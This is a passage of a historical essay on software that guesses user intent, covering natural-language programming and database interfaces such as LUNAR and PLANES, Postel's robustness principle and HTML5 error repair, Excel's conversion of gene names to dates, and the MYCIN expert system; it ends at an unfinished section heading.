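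But the argument about symbols doesn't depend on it. Dijkstra argued that people can work with formal text by following a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. For example, suppose a pupil is asked which number gives 12 when added to its own square. In symbols this is x² + x − 12 = 0, which the pupil can rewrite as (x − 3)(x + 4) = 0 to get the answers 3 and −4. Someone who tried whole numbers in their head would probably stop at 3 and might never consider negative numbers. Dijkstra called formal symbols a privilege because they let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius.

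Dijkstra thought the "naturalness" of ordinary language amounted to the ease of saying things "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He guessed that if computers had understood only ordinary language from the start, computer science would have consisted mainly of finding a way to get from ordinary language to a usable formal system. He suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be hard to build and just as hard to use.

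### What a perfect guesser would settle

Critics of programming in English tend to conflate three claims: that English is ambiguous, that it is verbose, and that writing in a formal language makes people work out what they want.

Ambiguity would then no longer be a problem between the user and the computer, since someone who wanted the mean would get the mean. But an auditor who read the instruction a year later would still have only the ambiguous sentence, unless the computer had also recorded its interpretation in a more exact form.

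Verbosity would matter even less, since a few words could convey a long request. Rapidwrite had already reduced the amount of writing in COBOL by giving long statements short forms, which required no guessing by the computer.

The claim about finding out what one wants is different, because a user who has never thought about a list without positive numbers has no intention for that case, and even a perfect guesser can't find one. The computer can choose an answer itself or ask the user. Sammet's computer, which asks questions, is therefore a better reply to Dijkstra than a perfect guesser. But it would have to work through the possible cases to know what to ask, and that is the work Dijkstra valued in formal notation. The user would also still have no notation of their own in which to check the answer or reason about it.

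### What people wrote when nobody taught them a language

Lance Miller of IBM studied how people who had never programmed wrote procedures in English. He asked 14 college students to imagine they were file clerks writing instructions for a new colleague. They had three files of employee records and wrote instructions for the same six tasks, such as listing everyone over 50 who earned more than $8 an hour. Each task needed at least five steps. The students took about four hours on average, including half an hour of training.

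The students' 84 sets of instructions contained 8,708 words but only 610 different ones, and Miller thought a good dictionary of synonyms might deal with much of the variation. Working out what the words referred to was harder. For 42% of references to data, a reader had to look outside the current step to tell which data the student meant, and for 24% the previous step was not enough either.

The students also rarely said what to do next. Such instructions made up 9% of their actions on one group of tasks and 3% on the other, compared with 22% of the commands in a collection of Fortran programs by Stanford students. Nobody wrote a full "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". Miller showed about two dozen other people, also without training in programming, two steps that told them to check whether a person was over 50 and write down the name. Almost all said that if the person was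 not over 50, they would of course go on to the next person.

A good guesser could fill that gap, and many of the others. On each of the two simplest tasks, the 14 students left out only one necessary action between them. On the task with the most complicated conditions, they left out 54. Many of these omissions concerned moving between files. Two files were in order of name and the third was in order of employee number, so a clerk who knew only a name had to look up the number first. In a task about pay, some students forgot to say that the clerk should multiply hours by hourly wage, though few clerks would need telling. (Miller's own wording was open here. It asked for the wages that employees "should receive", and the file listed a deduction for savings bonds.)

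Miller saw two possible explanations for the omissions. The students might have known the whole procedure but not written it all down, in which case a better interpreter would help. Or they might not have worked it out, as Dijkstra would have expected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether formal notation would have prevented the omissions, because no group solved the same tasks in a programming language. Miller concluded that unrestricted English would be out of reach for years, and doubted that it would turn everyone into a programmer even if it worked.

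### A working system for a small world

Biermann and Ballard were more optimistic in *Toward Natural Language Computation* (1980), arguing that careful design could overcome some of the objections to programming in English and that others might be wrong. Their system, the Natural Language Computer (NLC), had started working in 1979. It displayed tables of numbers and carried out typed English commands to change entries, rows and columns. Users could define new verbs and have the system repeat steps. It showed the result of each command within a few seconds, and users could reverse a command that had gone wrong with "backup".

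Biermann, Ballard and Sigmon (1983), in *An Experimental Study of Natural Language Programming*, tested NLC on people. According to a summary in Biermann, Rodman and colleagues' *Interactive Natural Language Problem Solving*, 23 participants used it to solve problems like those in a first programming course. NLC processed 81% of their sentences correctly, and the participants were quite satisfied with it.

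That figure would be poor for a program that people write in full and then leave to run. If each sentence has an independent 81% chance of success, all ten sentences in a ten-sentence program will succeed only about 12% of the time. NLC's users could watch the table and rephrase or undo one command at a time, so they could easily recover from a failure. NLC also had to handle only tables, while Miller's students wrote about employees, pay and files, and relied on readers who knew how offices work.

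By 1983 the group had NLC working with speech, but the recognizer made many errors. Biermann and colleagues described how NLC might repair them by guessing. If the recognizer reported "Double", an unidentified word, and then "nine and add column four to it", the missing word could be "entry", "row" or "column". Adding a column to a single entry makes no sense, and people add columns to columns far more often than to rows, so "column" would be the best guess. If the table had only seven columns, NLC would also replace "nine" with "five", which sounds similar. It would then double column five, add column four to it, and display the new table without mentioning either correction. A user who had meant something else could say "backup".

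## Asking databases questions in English, 1967 to 1995

The database questions that Sammet set apart from programs have fewer possible meanings because a database's tables hold only certain kinds of facts. A program that only looks things up can't delete anyone's files, but it can return a wrong answer that looks right.

William Woods worked on such questions in his 1967 doctoral thesis at Harvard. Earlier programs usually turned a question into a pattern and compared it with the way one particular database stored its facts, so they worked only with that database. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, describes his alternative, "procedural semantics", which represents the meaning of a question as a procedure for finding the answer. He first applied it to airline timetables, though without a real timetable to search. Next he wanted a database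 that nobody had designed for answering questions, so he chose the grammar his own program used to analyse English.

Woods then led the development of LUNAR at BBN, where Teitelman had built DWIM. (A later BBN project on speech had the name HWIM, for "Hear What I Mean".)

### From a geologist's question to a query

NASA supported LUNAR so that geologists could search the chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks, a table of 13,000 entries. A geologist might ask, "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?" Without LUNAR, the geologist would have had to know that the database listed aluminum as AL203, after its oxide, and high-alkali rocks as TYPEAS. The geologist would also have had to know the names of the file and its fields, and do some programming.

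LUNAR first analysed the grammar of the sentence. Its parser used an *augmented transition network*, a set of states joined by arcs, and followed arcs from a starting state to a final one. Some arcs used up one word of the right type, such as a noun. Others sent the parser through a separate network to find a whole phrase before continuing. A third kind led to a new state without using any words. The network was "augmented" because its arcs could also run tests and store parts of the sentence for later. For the aluminum question, the parser produced a tree with "average" above "concentration", and "aluminum" and "high-alkali rocks" below that.

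LUNAR then applied semantic rules, each pairing a pattern in the tree with part of a query. One rule matched sentences whose subject was a rock sample, whose verb was "have" or "contain", and whose object was an element, oxide or isotope. It turned "S10046 contains silicon" into (CONTAIN S10046 SI02). In the aluminum question, the rule for "average" required a set of quantities, so LUNAR had to interpret "concentration", which in turn required a substance and some samples. The dictionary replaced "aluminum" with AL203, and another rule translated the type of rock into TYPEAS.

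Woods prints the resulting query for silicon in breccias, another type of rock. With the codes changed and the empty conditions left out, it becomes:

```
(FOR THE X1 / (SEQL (AVERAGE X2 /
    (UNION X3 / (SEQ TYPEAS) ;
      (SETOF X4 / (DATALINE X3 OVERALL AL203))))) ;
  (PRINTOUT X1))
```

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. DATALINE finds the measurements of aluminum in one rock, UNION pools the measurements from all the high-alkali rocks, AVERAGE takes their mean, and PRINTOUT prints it. Each of these operations was a Lisp function, so LUNAR could run its representation of the question's meaning as a program.

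This query gives every measurement equal weight, so a rock with three measurements counts three times, which the geologist may not have considered. Suppose one rock has three measurements of 10% and the only other rock has one of 14%. LUNAR would answer 11%, but the average of the two rocks is 12%. If the geologist had typed "in each high-alkali rock", LUNAR would have printed a separate average for each rock. Woods thought "every" and "all" were less clear, and slightly preferred a single overall average for them.

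Building queries from small parts also let LUNAR answer questions nobody had planned for. For example, it already needed a way to go through the minerals one by one, so it could also list or count them.

Some of its guesses were cruder. In "Give me the average analysis of breccias for all major elements", the last four words could grammatically belong to "breccias", "analysis" or "give". Woods had a general method for choosing the most plausible of these, but the demonstration version attached a phrase to the nearest word that could take it. If a rule then could not find a phrase it needed, it searched a list of other places where the phrase might have been attached. Woods acknowledged that this was a patch to handle a few cases and did not solve the problem.

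### What the 1971 demonstration measured

When geologists put questions to a preliminary version of LUNAR in 1971, it answered 78% correctly. It failed on 12% because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and on 10% because of significant problems in parsing or interpretation. Tennant (1980), in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, gives the total as 111 requests.

The geologists had no instructions about phrasing, which makes 78% impressive. But the organizers excluded questions about anything outside the database, and comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. Tennant also points out that a typist entered the questions, so the test didn't include the geologists' own spelling, punctuation or abbreviations. The 78% therefore measures how well LUNAR handled the wording of questions within its scope. LUNAR never had a full test in operational use, so nobody found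 out how often working geologists would ask such questions.

### Ships, dialogues and portable systems

LADDER, a late-1970s system that answered questions about naval ships, combined grammar and meaning in a *semantic grammar*. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) illustrates the idea with an example about moon rocks. An ordinary grammar accepts any noun after "contains", including "light". A semantic grammar replaces nouns with categories such as "substance" and "radiation", and accepts only a substance after "contains". This excludes many nonsensical readings early on, but the categories are specific to one subject, so LADDER needed a new grammar for every new application.

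LADDER's coverage could also be patchy. According to Tennant, it accepted "What is the distance between PECOS and Honolulu", where PECOS is a ship, but rejected the same question without "the". It also rejected the question when Honolulu came before PECOS.

RENDEZVOUS came from a group at IBM under Edgar Codd, who had developed the relational model, in which a database consists of tables. As Sammet had proposed, it asked the user about anything unclear, and it switched to menus when English failed. Tennant noted that its strictness made it less likely to misinterpret a question but more likely to reject a good one. Users also had to check the program's restatement of their question against the original, which people found difficult.

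CHAT-80, from the early 1980s, translated English questions into expressions in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and evaluated them against a database also written in Prolog. Its code circulated widely and became the basis of several other experimental systems. Each question had to be complete, so someone who had just asked for the price of the three largest disks could not follow up with "speed?" and had to type the whole question again.

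TEAM's designers wanted database administrators to be able to set it up for a new database without knowing anything about language processing. According to *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases*, by Thompson, Ross and colleagues, TEAM prompted the administrator for information such as synonyms, verb forms and which columns contained numbers.

*Natural language interfaces to databases* (Copestake and Sparck Jones, 1990) uses an imaginary university database to show how much information an interface can need. The database records which lecturer gives each course and which students take it. To answer "Who teaches Smith mathematics?", the interface needs the information that teaching someone means giving a course that the person takes, and that algebra is part of mathematics. The query takes eight lines in SQL, the usual language for querying relational databases.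 English is attractive mainly because it spares the user from writing those eight lines, but somebody first has to define "teach" for the program. The language models that now translate English into SQL have already learned a great deal about such words. Copestake and Sparck Jones concluded that designers had to trade portability against coverage.

### Fourteen pilots test PLANES

PLANES, developed at the University of Illinois, answered questions about the maintenance and flights of US Navy aircraft. In *The PLANES System* (1976), Waltz, Finin and colleagues estimated that the program could answer at most 25% of a novice's questions. They expected rapid improvement and thought 90% would be enough for a practical system. They believed that hardly any sentence about this subject was ambiguous, so any interpretation PLANES found would probably be the right one.

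PLANES mostly ignored the structure of sentences. It looked for phrases it could match to parts of a query, such as a type of aircraft or a date, and filled gaps from the previous question. This approach was meant to tolerate the clipped, ungrammatical English that people were likely to type. PLANES was more careful with spelling. When a user typed "Jule 1", it offered a choice of June or July.

Tennant tested PLANES on 14 aviation students, all of them pilots, who received a description of the data but no instruction in using the program. He presented seven problems as empty tables and graphs, so that the wording of the problems would not suggest how to phrase a question. An expert could have solved all seven with eight questions. The students entered 28 on average, in sessions of one and a half to two hours, and solved about five problems each.

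They made 429 requests altogether. Tennant set aside 27 that had run into bugs unrelated to language, and classified the other 402:

| Result | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Handled properly | 68.4% |
| Handled improperly | 29.1% |
| Not interpreted | 2.5% |

PLANES thus misinterpreted nearly 12 requests for every one it failed to interpret. About three in ten of its interpretations were wrong, which is evidence against the designers' belief that an interpretation, once found, would probably be right. When one user asked for "the time taken for flight from June 26 to June 30 1973", PLANES recognized the opening words "What is the time" and replied with the time of day.

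Few mistakes were as obvious as that, so PLANES displayed a paraphrase of each request for the user to approve before searching the database. The paraphrase looked more like a database query than English, and PLANES could not have interpreted it as a question. Even so, wrong answers accounted for less than 10% of the marks the students lost. They lost most of the rest because they ran out of time or knew they had failed to get the data. In this experiment, the wrong guesses seem to have done far more to waste the students' time than to mislead them, perhaps because the students knew what kind of answer they needed.

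The success rate for individual students ranged from 39.1% to 89.4%, but Tennant warned against reading much into it. One problem required finding how many hours a plane had been out of service in each month of 1973. A student who asked about each month separately could get twelve successes. Students who got the whole year with one or two questions had overall success rates about 20 points lower, because they usually had some failures while trying for a better question. The students who went month by month retyped the entire sentence each time, although PLANES would have accepted just "Feb" and "Mar" after the question about January.

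The test was also easier than real use. In earlier trials, people had asked about events "on May 16 and 17", which PLANES could not interpret, and had tried many other wordings before finding one that worked, "between May 16 and 17". Tennant therefore avoided problems that involved lists of dates. Even on the remaining problems, PLANES took an average of 68 seconds to respond, and its designers had written in 1976 that users would start to lose interest after a minute.

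### Why the market did not arrive

In 1985 the research company Ovum predicted that an interface in ordinary language would be "a standard option" for database users by 1987. Several products were available by then or soon afterwards. INTELLECT, which grew out of a research system called ROBOT, was fairly successful, but it was expensive and needed a lot of customization. Thompson and colleagues estimated that this took about a day for a bare-bones version and a month for a finished one. Symantec's Q&A was a cheap program for personal computers, developed by a team that included Gary Hendrix, who had worked on LADDER. It sold well, but Copestake and Sparck Jones attributed this partly to its other features, and many buyers did not use its English interface.

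A more ambitious product, called Natural Language, cost at least $5,000, plus at least $10,000 for the tools to adapt it to a database. It tried to extract a query from any input whose words were in its vocabulary, sometimes with strange results. IBM withdrew its own product, LanguageAccess, in October 1992. In 1995, according to Androutsopoulos and colleagues, people still treated such interfaces as research projects or curiosities.

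One reason was that users could not see which questions an interface could handle. MASQUE, a descendant of CHAT-80, could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but not the same question ending in "bordering the Baltic and Sweden". Users who succeeded with the longer version would expect the shorter one to work, while those who tried the shorter one first might conclude that the program could not combine two conditions, and never try a wording it could handle. A form may be much more limited, but its boxes show users what they can ask.

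When a question failed, the user often couldn't tell whether the problem was the wording or the data. People kept rephrasing questions about salaries when the database contained no salaries. Others gave up on information the database did contain because they didn't realize that a different wording would work. Some programs tried to explain what had gone wrong, such as by pointing out an unknown word. Many just asked the user to rephrase the question, which didn't help if the data wasn't there.

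Users also assumed that a program that could process English had common sense. Copestake and Sparck Jones quote a 1989 magazine article that rated Natural Language's English above that of the average gas-station attendant. Most interfaces could not reason at all. When asked for the job titles of employees "in los angeles", one early program that only matched word patterns reported the state where each employee worked, because it had read "in" as the postal code for Indiana. This mixture of competence and abrupt failure is a form of brittleness, which expert systems of the same period also had.

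A more capable system could even make such expectations worse. Copestake and Sparck Jones imagined a student who wants to study particle physics and asks which courses to take first. A program could look up the formal requirements, but they thought it shouldn't try to answer such questions, because the student would take the answer as personal advice from a system that knew nothing else about them. They were right that users would generalize from such an answer, though that is a strange reason to withhold a useful list.

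Thompson, Tennant and their colleagues tried a different remedy, a program called NLMENU. Users built an English sentence by choosing words and phrases from menus, which at each step offered only the choices that the program could process next. Every finished sentence worked, and the menus showed what the program covered. But the sentences were stilted ("Find parts whose part color is red or blue"), and users could no longer put questions in their own words. Like COBOL, this was a formal language that looked like English, but the menus meant that users didn't have to memorize it.

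### When English is easier than a form

English is also ambiguous in ways that forms and query languages are not. Taken literally, "List all applicants who live in California and Arizona" asks for people who live in both states, which would normally match nobody. A system called EUFID detected that this reading was impossible and changed "and" to "or". Sometimes both readings make sense. When a user asked BBN's commercial product Parlance for the average salary of "blacks and hispanics", it printed the average for each group and the average for the two together. A program that deletes files has to choose one reading or ask the user, but a database program can print both answers because an extra table takes only a moment to read.

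Some questions are also easier to put in English than in a form. "Which department has no programmers?" is an example from Androutsopoulos and colleagues. A form may have a box for an employee's job, but it rarely has a way to ask for departments where nobody does that job. "Which company supplies every department?" causes similar trouble. SQL can express both, but even the question about programmers needs one query inside another:

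```
SELECT department FROM departments
WHERE department NOT IN
  (SELECT department FROM employees
   WHERE job = 'programmer')
```

Androutsopoulos and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 55 people, from novices to programmers, tried SQL, a graphical interface, and an earlier version of Natural Language after some training in each. None of the three was best overall, and people did about equally well with all of them on most queries. English seemed to have an advantage for queries that combined data from many tables and for queries unlike those they had practised. Designers are also least likely to have prepared forms for these queries.

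## Accepting malformed input in protocols, browsers and spreadsheets, 1980 to 2026

A database program can ask its user to clarify a question it cannot interpret, but a program that receives a faulty message from another program usually has nobody to ask. The programmer who wrote the sending program may work for a different company and never learn of the fault. The receiving program can either reject the message or try to work out what that programmer intended.

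Jon Postel edited the early internet specifications, which appear in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. In January 1980, in *DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (1980), he told programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". This rule is called the *robustness principle*, or Postel's law. He explained it more fully the same month in *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (1980). Different people would write the programs and might interpret the specification differently, so each program should send well-formed messages but accept any message it could interpret, and not object to "technical errors where the meaning is still clear".

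Teitelman held DWIM to much the same standard. But DWIM usually showed its corrections to the programmer who had made the mistake, while a lenient receiver normally accepts malformed input without notifying the sender.

The principle helped because specifications have gaps. Suppose a specification requires a space between two fields, and one programmer takes this to mean exactly one space while another allows several. If both programs send one space and accept any number, they can communicate despite the ambiguity. Resolving such ambiguities could be hard. In *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011), Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program Sendmail, describes the first InterOp conference, where engineers from companies with competing versions of a file-sharing system spent 11 days in one room. They argued over ambiguities late into the night before most of the products worked together.

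RFC 1122 extended the principle in 1989. According to *Robustness Principle* in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, programmers should prepare for every conceivable error and assume that the network is full of malicious senders. If a specification lists four error codes, a program must keep working when it receives a fifth, since the list may grow. Senders should also avoid legal but obscure features that other machines might handle badly.

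### How an accepted error becomes a rule

Allman uses an imaginary message format to show both sides of leniency. The format has a spare field that senders must set to zero. If receivers don't check it, a later version of the format can use the field without breaking older programs. But suppose one company's program never sets the field, so its messages contain whatever was left in memory:

1. Existing receivers ignore the field, so the faulty messages get through.
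2. The company sees its program working and has no reason to look for an error.
3. Someone writes a stricter receiver, which rejects the messages. Its users see it fail where older programs worked and blame the new one, so its programmers learn to accept the error too.
4. When a new version finally needs the field, so many programs are filling it with garbage that the designers have to work around them.

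*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413; Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) argues that widely used protocols tend to settle in one of two stable conditions. If most receivers are strict, a faulty new program fails immediately and its developers fix it. If most are lenient, faulty programs survive, and their errors become an unwritten standard that every new receiver has to tolerate. Moving from leniency to strictness is hard because the first company to try it loses users.

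One of their examples doesn't fit this account well. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, some servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, although extensions could come in any order. Clients had to put a non-empty extension last. Here the receivers were too strict and the senders accommodated them, so the burden seems to come from working around other people's bugs, whichever side does it.

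The threshold rule for acting on a guess leaves out this burden if it counts only the current user's time. A user whose program accepts a faulty message benefits at once, but most of the burden falls on people who write other programs years later. Accepting faulty messages can therefore be sensible for each program's own users and still make the protocol worse for everyone.

### Bold and italic tags in the wrong order

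Web pages show how far this can go. In HTML, the language of web pages, `<b>` starts bold text and `</b>` ends it, while `<i>` and `</i>` do the same for italics. The pair that opens last should close first, as with brackets, so this line is wrong:

```
<b>bold <i>both</b> italic</i>
```

The author fairly clearly intended one word in bold, one in both styles and one in italics. An early browser could display exactly that by treating the tags as switches. In the late 1990s, however, browsers began letting scripts change pages, and scripts treat a page as a tree in which each element sits entirely inside another. Overlapping elements don't fit into a tree, so browsers had to represent them some other way.

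| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| End the italics where the bold ends | The last word is plain |
| Ignore the early `</b>` | The last word is bold too, and so is whatever follows |
| End the italics with the bold, then restart them | Looks right, but there are two italic elements |
| Let the elements overlap | Looks right, with one italic element, but the page is not a tree |

When HTML tags were closed in the wrong order, Internet Explorer let the elements overlap, while Mozilla's browser split them. A script that counted the italic elements could get different answers in the two browsers even when the page looked identical in both. No specification listed these repairs, so anyone building a new browser had to discover them by experiment.

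In 1998 the World Wide Web Consortium published XML, a general format for structured documents. XML required programs to stop normal processing at the first error. The consortium then redefined HTML as an XML format called XHTML. A browser that followed the rule showed an error message for a page with misnested tags, so the page's author would almost certainly notice the mistake.

But the error message often appeared to a reader who couldn't fix the page. A stray "&" in a comment or an advertisement could break it. Any browser that showed the page anyway would look better than one that refused. Internet Explorer did not display pages sent as XHTML until version 9, in 2011, so most authors who wrote XHTML labelled it as ordinary HTML, and browsers went on repairing it.

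HTML5, which browser makers started developing in 2004, specifies the repairs exactly. The browser keeps one list of open elements and another of formatting still in force. When it reaches `</b>` in the example, it closes both elements to preserve the tree, but takes only bold off the formatting list. When the next text arrives, italics are still on that list, so the browser opens a new italic element:

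```
<b>bold <i>both</i></b><i> italic</i>
```

The web adopted this remedy. The consortium stopped work on the next version of XHTML in 2009, and all the major browsers now follow HTML5's repair rules. XML kept its own rule, which works better when programs exchange data and a programmer can fix the program that produced the error.

HTML5 in effect made malformed pages part of a formal language by defining the one page that any string of characters produces. Authors can now see what their readers will see, but HTML5 did not make browsers better at guessing what authors want. If an author forgets `</b>`, every browser makes the rest of the page bold, whatever the author wanted.

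Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which routes they offer. Its 2006 specification required a network to reset the connection after a malformed update. According to Thomson and Schinazi, many programs used milder responses, such as treating only the affected route as withdrawn. A new specification in 2015 allowed this and gave precise rules for each kind of error.

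### Should receivers stop being lenient?

Allman thought the principle had suited an internet of people who cooperated, but that a more hostile world had made leniency dangerous. He also gave an example from his own program, Sendmail, which added the local domain name (the part after the @) when a sender's address lacked one. This worked inside most companies but not on machines that hosted mail for several organizations. It also gave developers little reason to fix faulty mail programs. Some critics thought Sendmail should have accepted the address unchanged.

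Allman still recommended moderation. If receivers insisted on a zero in the spare field, the format would be almost impossible to extend. Some websites also reject email addresses containing "+", even though these are legal.

In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) proposed a clearer limit than "moderation": "Be definite about what you accept." They advised programmers to define valid messages with a formal grammar, generate the checking code from it, and keep the format simple. For the most complex formats, no program can separate valid messages from invalid ones in every case. They argued that such formats break RFC 1122's rule that software should deal with every conceivable error, because nobody can prepare for all the possible errors in them.

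This helps explain why some leniency is safe. An unknown error code takes up a known amount of space, so the program can still read everything after it. A damaged length field is worse, because the program looks for the rest of the message in the wrong place. HTML5 meets the demand to be definite but, with its long list of repairs, hardly the demand to be simple.

Security also suffers when two programs read the same message differently. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, calls this a parser differential. Suppose a payment message contains two amounts. The program that checks payments reads the first and approves it, but the program that sends the money reads the second. Both programs have followed their own rules, yet the amount sent was never checked. This is more likely with lenient programs because each can repair a faulty message in its own way.

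HTML5's common rules reduced such differences between browsers, but a program that filters web pages for dangerous content may still read a page differently from the browser that displays it. In 2025 the HTML standard changed how browsers convert a page back into text, so that angle brackets inside an element's attributes are less likely to be mistaken for tags when a program reads the text again.

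Early drafts of RFC 9413 opposed the robustness principle more strongly than the final version does. One had "postel-was-wrong" in its file name. A later draft from June 2022, Schinazi's *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, still advised people who actively maintained a protocol to avoid the principle. The final version accepts it as protection against software defects and attacks, but argues that silently accepting faulty input does damage over time. Its main remedy is maintenance, which means that programmers should get ambiguous specifications changed and report bugs in other people's programs to their developers. Fatal errors help by making faults visible early.

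The Internet Architecture Board's approval of the document was "broad but not unanimous", because some engineers doubted that its advice applied in all situations. Thomson and Schinazi acknowledge that the advice is little use for devices whose software nobody can update, and that shutting out faulty programs can split a protocol into incompatible versions.

Others defended Postel by interpreting his rule more narrowly. Levine (2019), in *The Postel Principle*, took it to cover ambiguous specifications, not other people's bugs. In *OT* (2024), Levine added that people who had known Postel agreed. Postel's own explanation only partly supports this reading. He starts with differing interpretations, but he also tells receivers to accept "technical errors" as long as the meaning is clear. That condition does limit the rule. A reader can see what the person who wrote the misnested tags wanted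 on the screen, but not which tree they wanted, and that person had probably never thought about the tree.

Levine also pointed out that mail servers tend to be very strict. Badly written spam programs break the protocol's rules and real mail software doesn't, so errors help to identify spam.

### Genes that became dates

Spreadsheets are lenient towards people as well as programs. A user can type a date in many forms, and Excel will store it as a date. But some gene names look like dates, and by default Excel turned SEPT2 into "2-Sep" and MARCH1 into "1-Mar". It also took some laboratory identifiers for numbers in scientific notation, so that 2310009E13 became 2.31E+13. Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues (2004) first reported the problem in *Mistaken Identifiers*. It affected at least 30 gene names and, including the laboratory identifiers, at least 2,000 names in all.

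Excel replaced the gene's name with a number, because it stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900. A MARCH1 entered in 2016 became 42430, and changing the cell's format back to text shows that number instead of restoring the name. The date may not identify the gene either, because MARC1 and MARCH1 both become 1 March.

Three groups of researchers have checked the files that accompany scientific papers:

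| Audit | Sample | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ziemann and colleagues | 3,597 papers with Excel gene lists, from 18 journals, 2005–2015 | 704 (19.6%) |
| Abeysooriya and colleagues | 11,117 open-access papers with Excel gene lists, 2014–2020 | 3,436 (30.9%) |
| *Gene Updater* | 81 files with gene symbols, June 2022 | 28 (34.6%) |

These figures don't show that the problem was growing. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) covered far more journals than *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016), and its software also caught five-digit numbers like 42430. Those numbers accounted for about 16% of the affected files in one subset. Excluding that share would lower the later paper's rate only to about 26%, so the choice of papers probably explains some of the difference too. The rate in the later paper's sample stayed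 between 28% and 33% every year, which suggests that the publicity after 2016 changed little. *Gene Updater* (2022) used a small sample and counted files instead of papers.

The audits also counted a paper as affected if just one entry in its list of thousands of genes was a date. Some people have argued that such errors rarely change a paper's conclusions, and the audits did not test this. Abeysooriya and colleagues replied that the dates are a symptom of a larger problem, because spreadsheets let errors pass unnoticed into large files. A wrong number among other numbers is harder to spot than a date, which stands out once someone sorts the column.

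The conversions waste time even when they don't change a paper's conclusions. If the spreadsheet showed an error message instead, the researcher would still have the original list and could fix the column in seconds. Without one, a stranger reusing the published file may find "1-Mar" months later. They have to work out what happened, look for another column that identifies the gene, and check any analysis that used the list. Of the 987 affected files that Ziemann and colleagues found, 166 had no other column identifying the gene. Other databases may also have copied the error before anyone noticed it.

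If a correct date conversion saves 5 seconds and a wrong one later wastes four hours of somebody's time, converting is worthwhile only if the guess is right more than about 99.97% of the time. Excel might be that accurate across all its users, most of whom presumably want dates when they type something that looks like one. But in a column that also contains gene names such as TP53 and BRCA1, the guess is almost certainly wrong. Excel didn't check the rest of the column, although its later Flash Fill feature does look for patterns in neighbouring cells.

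The guesses also varied with the software and the user's language. In 2016 Google Sheets left gene names unchanged and LibreOffice converted them to dates, but by 2021 the reverse was true. AGO2 sometimes became a date in August, probably on computers set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and TAMM41 apparently became "Jan-41" because the Finnish for January is *tammikuu*.

By August 2020 the committee that approves human gene names had renamed 27 genes, according to the Progress Educational Trust, so MARCH1 became MARCHF1 and SEPT1 became SEPTIN1. As with faulty web pages, everyone else had adapted to a widely used program. *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022) explains that correct formatting would have prevented the conversions, but many researchers did not know they were happening. Renaming could not repair old files, and Abeysooriya and colleagues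 still found 1,544 vulnerable gene names across 104 groups of organisms, mostly vertebrates.

On 19 October 2023, Microsoft broadly released a setting that switches off the conversions (*Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up*, MyBroadband, 2023). In *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, Microsoft's Chirag Fifadra describes another option, which warns users before Excel converts data in a text file and lets them open the file unchanged. The setting that switches off conversions has no effect while a macro, an automated sequence of commands, is running. All three audits predate the setting's general release, so they can't show whether it has helped. Excel still converted dates by default, and researchers who don't know about the conversions have no reason to look for the setting.

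## Expert systems and programs that modelled their users, 1972 to 1999

Excel turned MARCH1 into a date because it had rules for dates and none for genes. The builders of *expert systems* tried to prevent such gaps by questioning specialists in one narrow subject and writing down what they knew as rules. The best-known of these programs was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University started in 1972 to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. MYCIN had to work out what was infecting a patient. This resembles working out what a user means, because in both tasks a program has to weigh incomplete evidence for several candidates and then decide what to do.

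MYCIN ran in Interlisp and corrected simple typing errors. In a consultation printed by van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, a doctor gives the source of a sample as "BLOD" and the program changes it to "BLOOD". MYCIN grew to about 500 rules. One of them, in slightly simpler wording, is:

```
IF    the organism's Gram stain is negative, and
      the organism is rod-shaped, and
      the organism is anaerobic
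THEN  there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides
```

A Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups, and anaerobic bacteria grow without oxygen. MYCIN applied such rules backwards, from conclusions to conditions. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions. If it needed a Gram stain result it didn't have, it tried to infer the result from other rules, and asked the doctor only if they failed. If the doctor couldn't answer, MYCIN skipped the rule. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply.

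The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN took the least certain of a rule's conditions and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. If a doctor was sure about the stain and the shape but only 0.8 certain that the organism was anaerobic, this rule contributed 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The factor was meant to approximate

(P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before)),

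which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. A factor of 0.6 would raise a probability of 20% to 68%.

The numbers turned out to mix how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book by MYCIN's builders. The threshold rule for acting on a guess keeps probability separate from the harm a mistake would do, but infectious disease experts were unwilling or unable to give MYCIN's builders a separate figure for each.

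This did less damage than it might have, because a program doesn't need to identify the right candidate when one action suits every likely one. In van Melle's example, MYCIN listed four possible organisms and recommended a single drug, gentamicin, that covered them all.

MYCIN's advice was good. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing which came from the program. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, and rated the choices of Stanford's own experts acceptable no more often.

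### A patient with cholera

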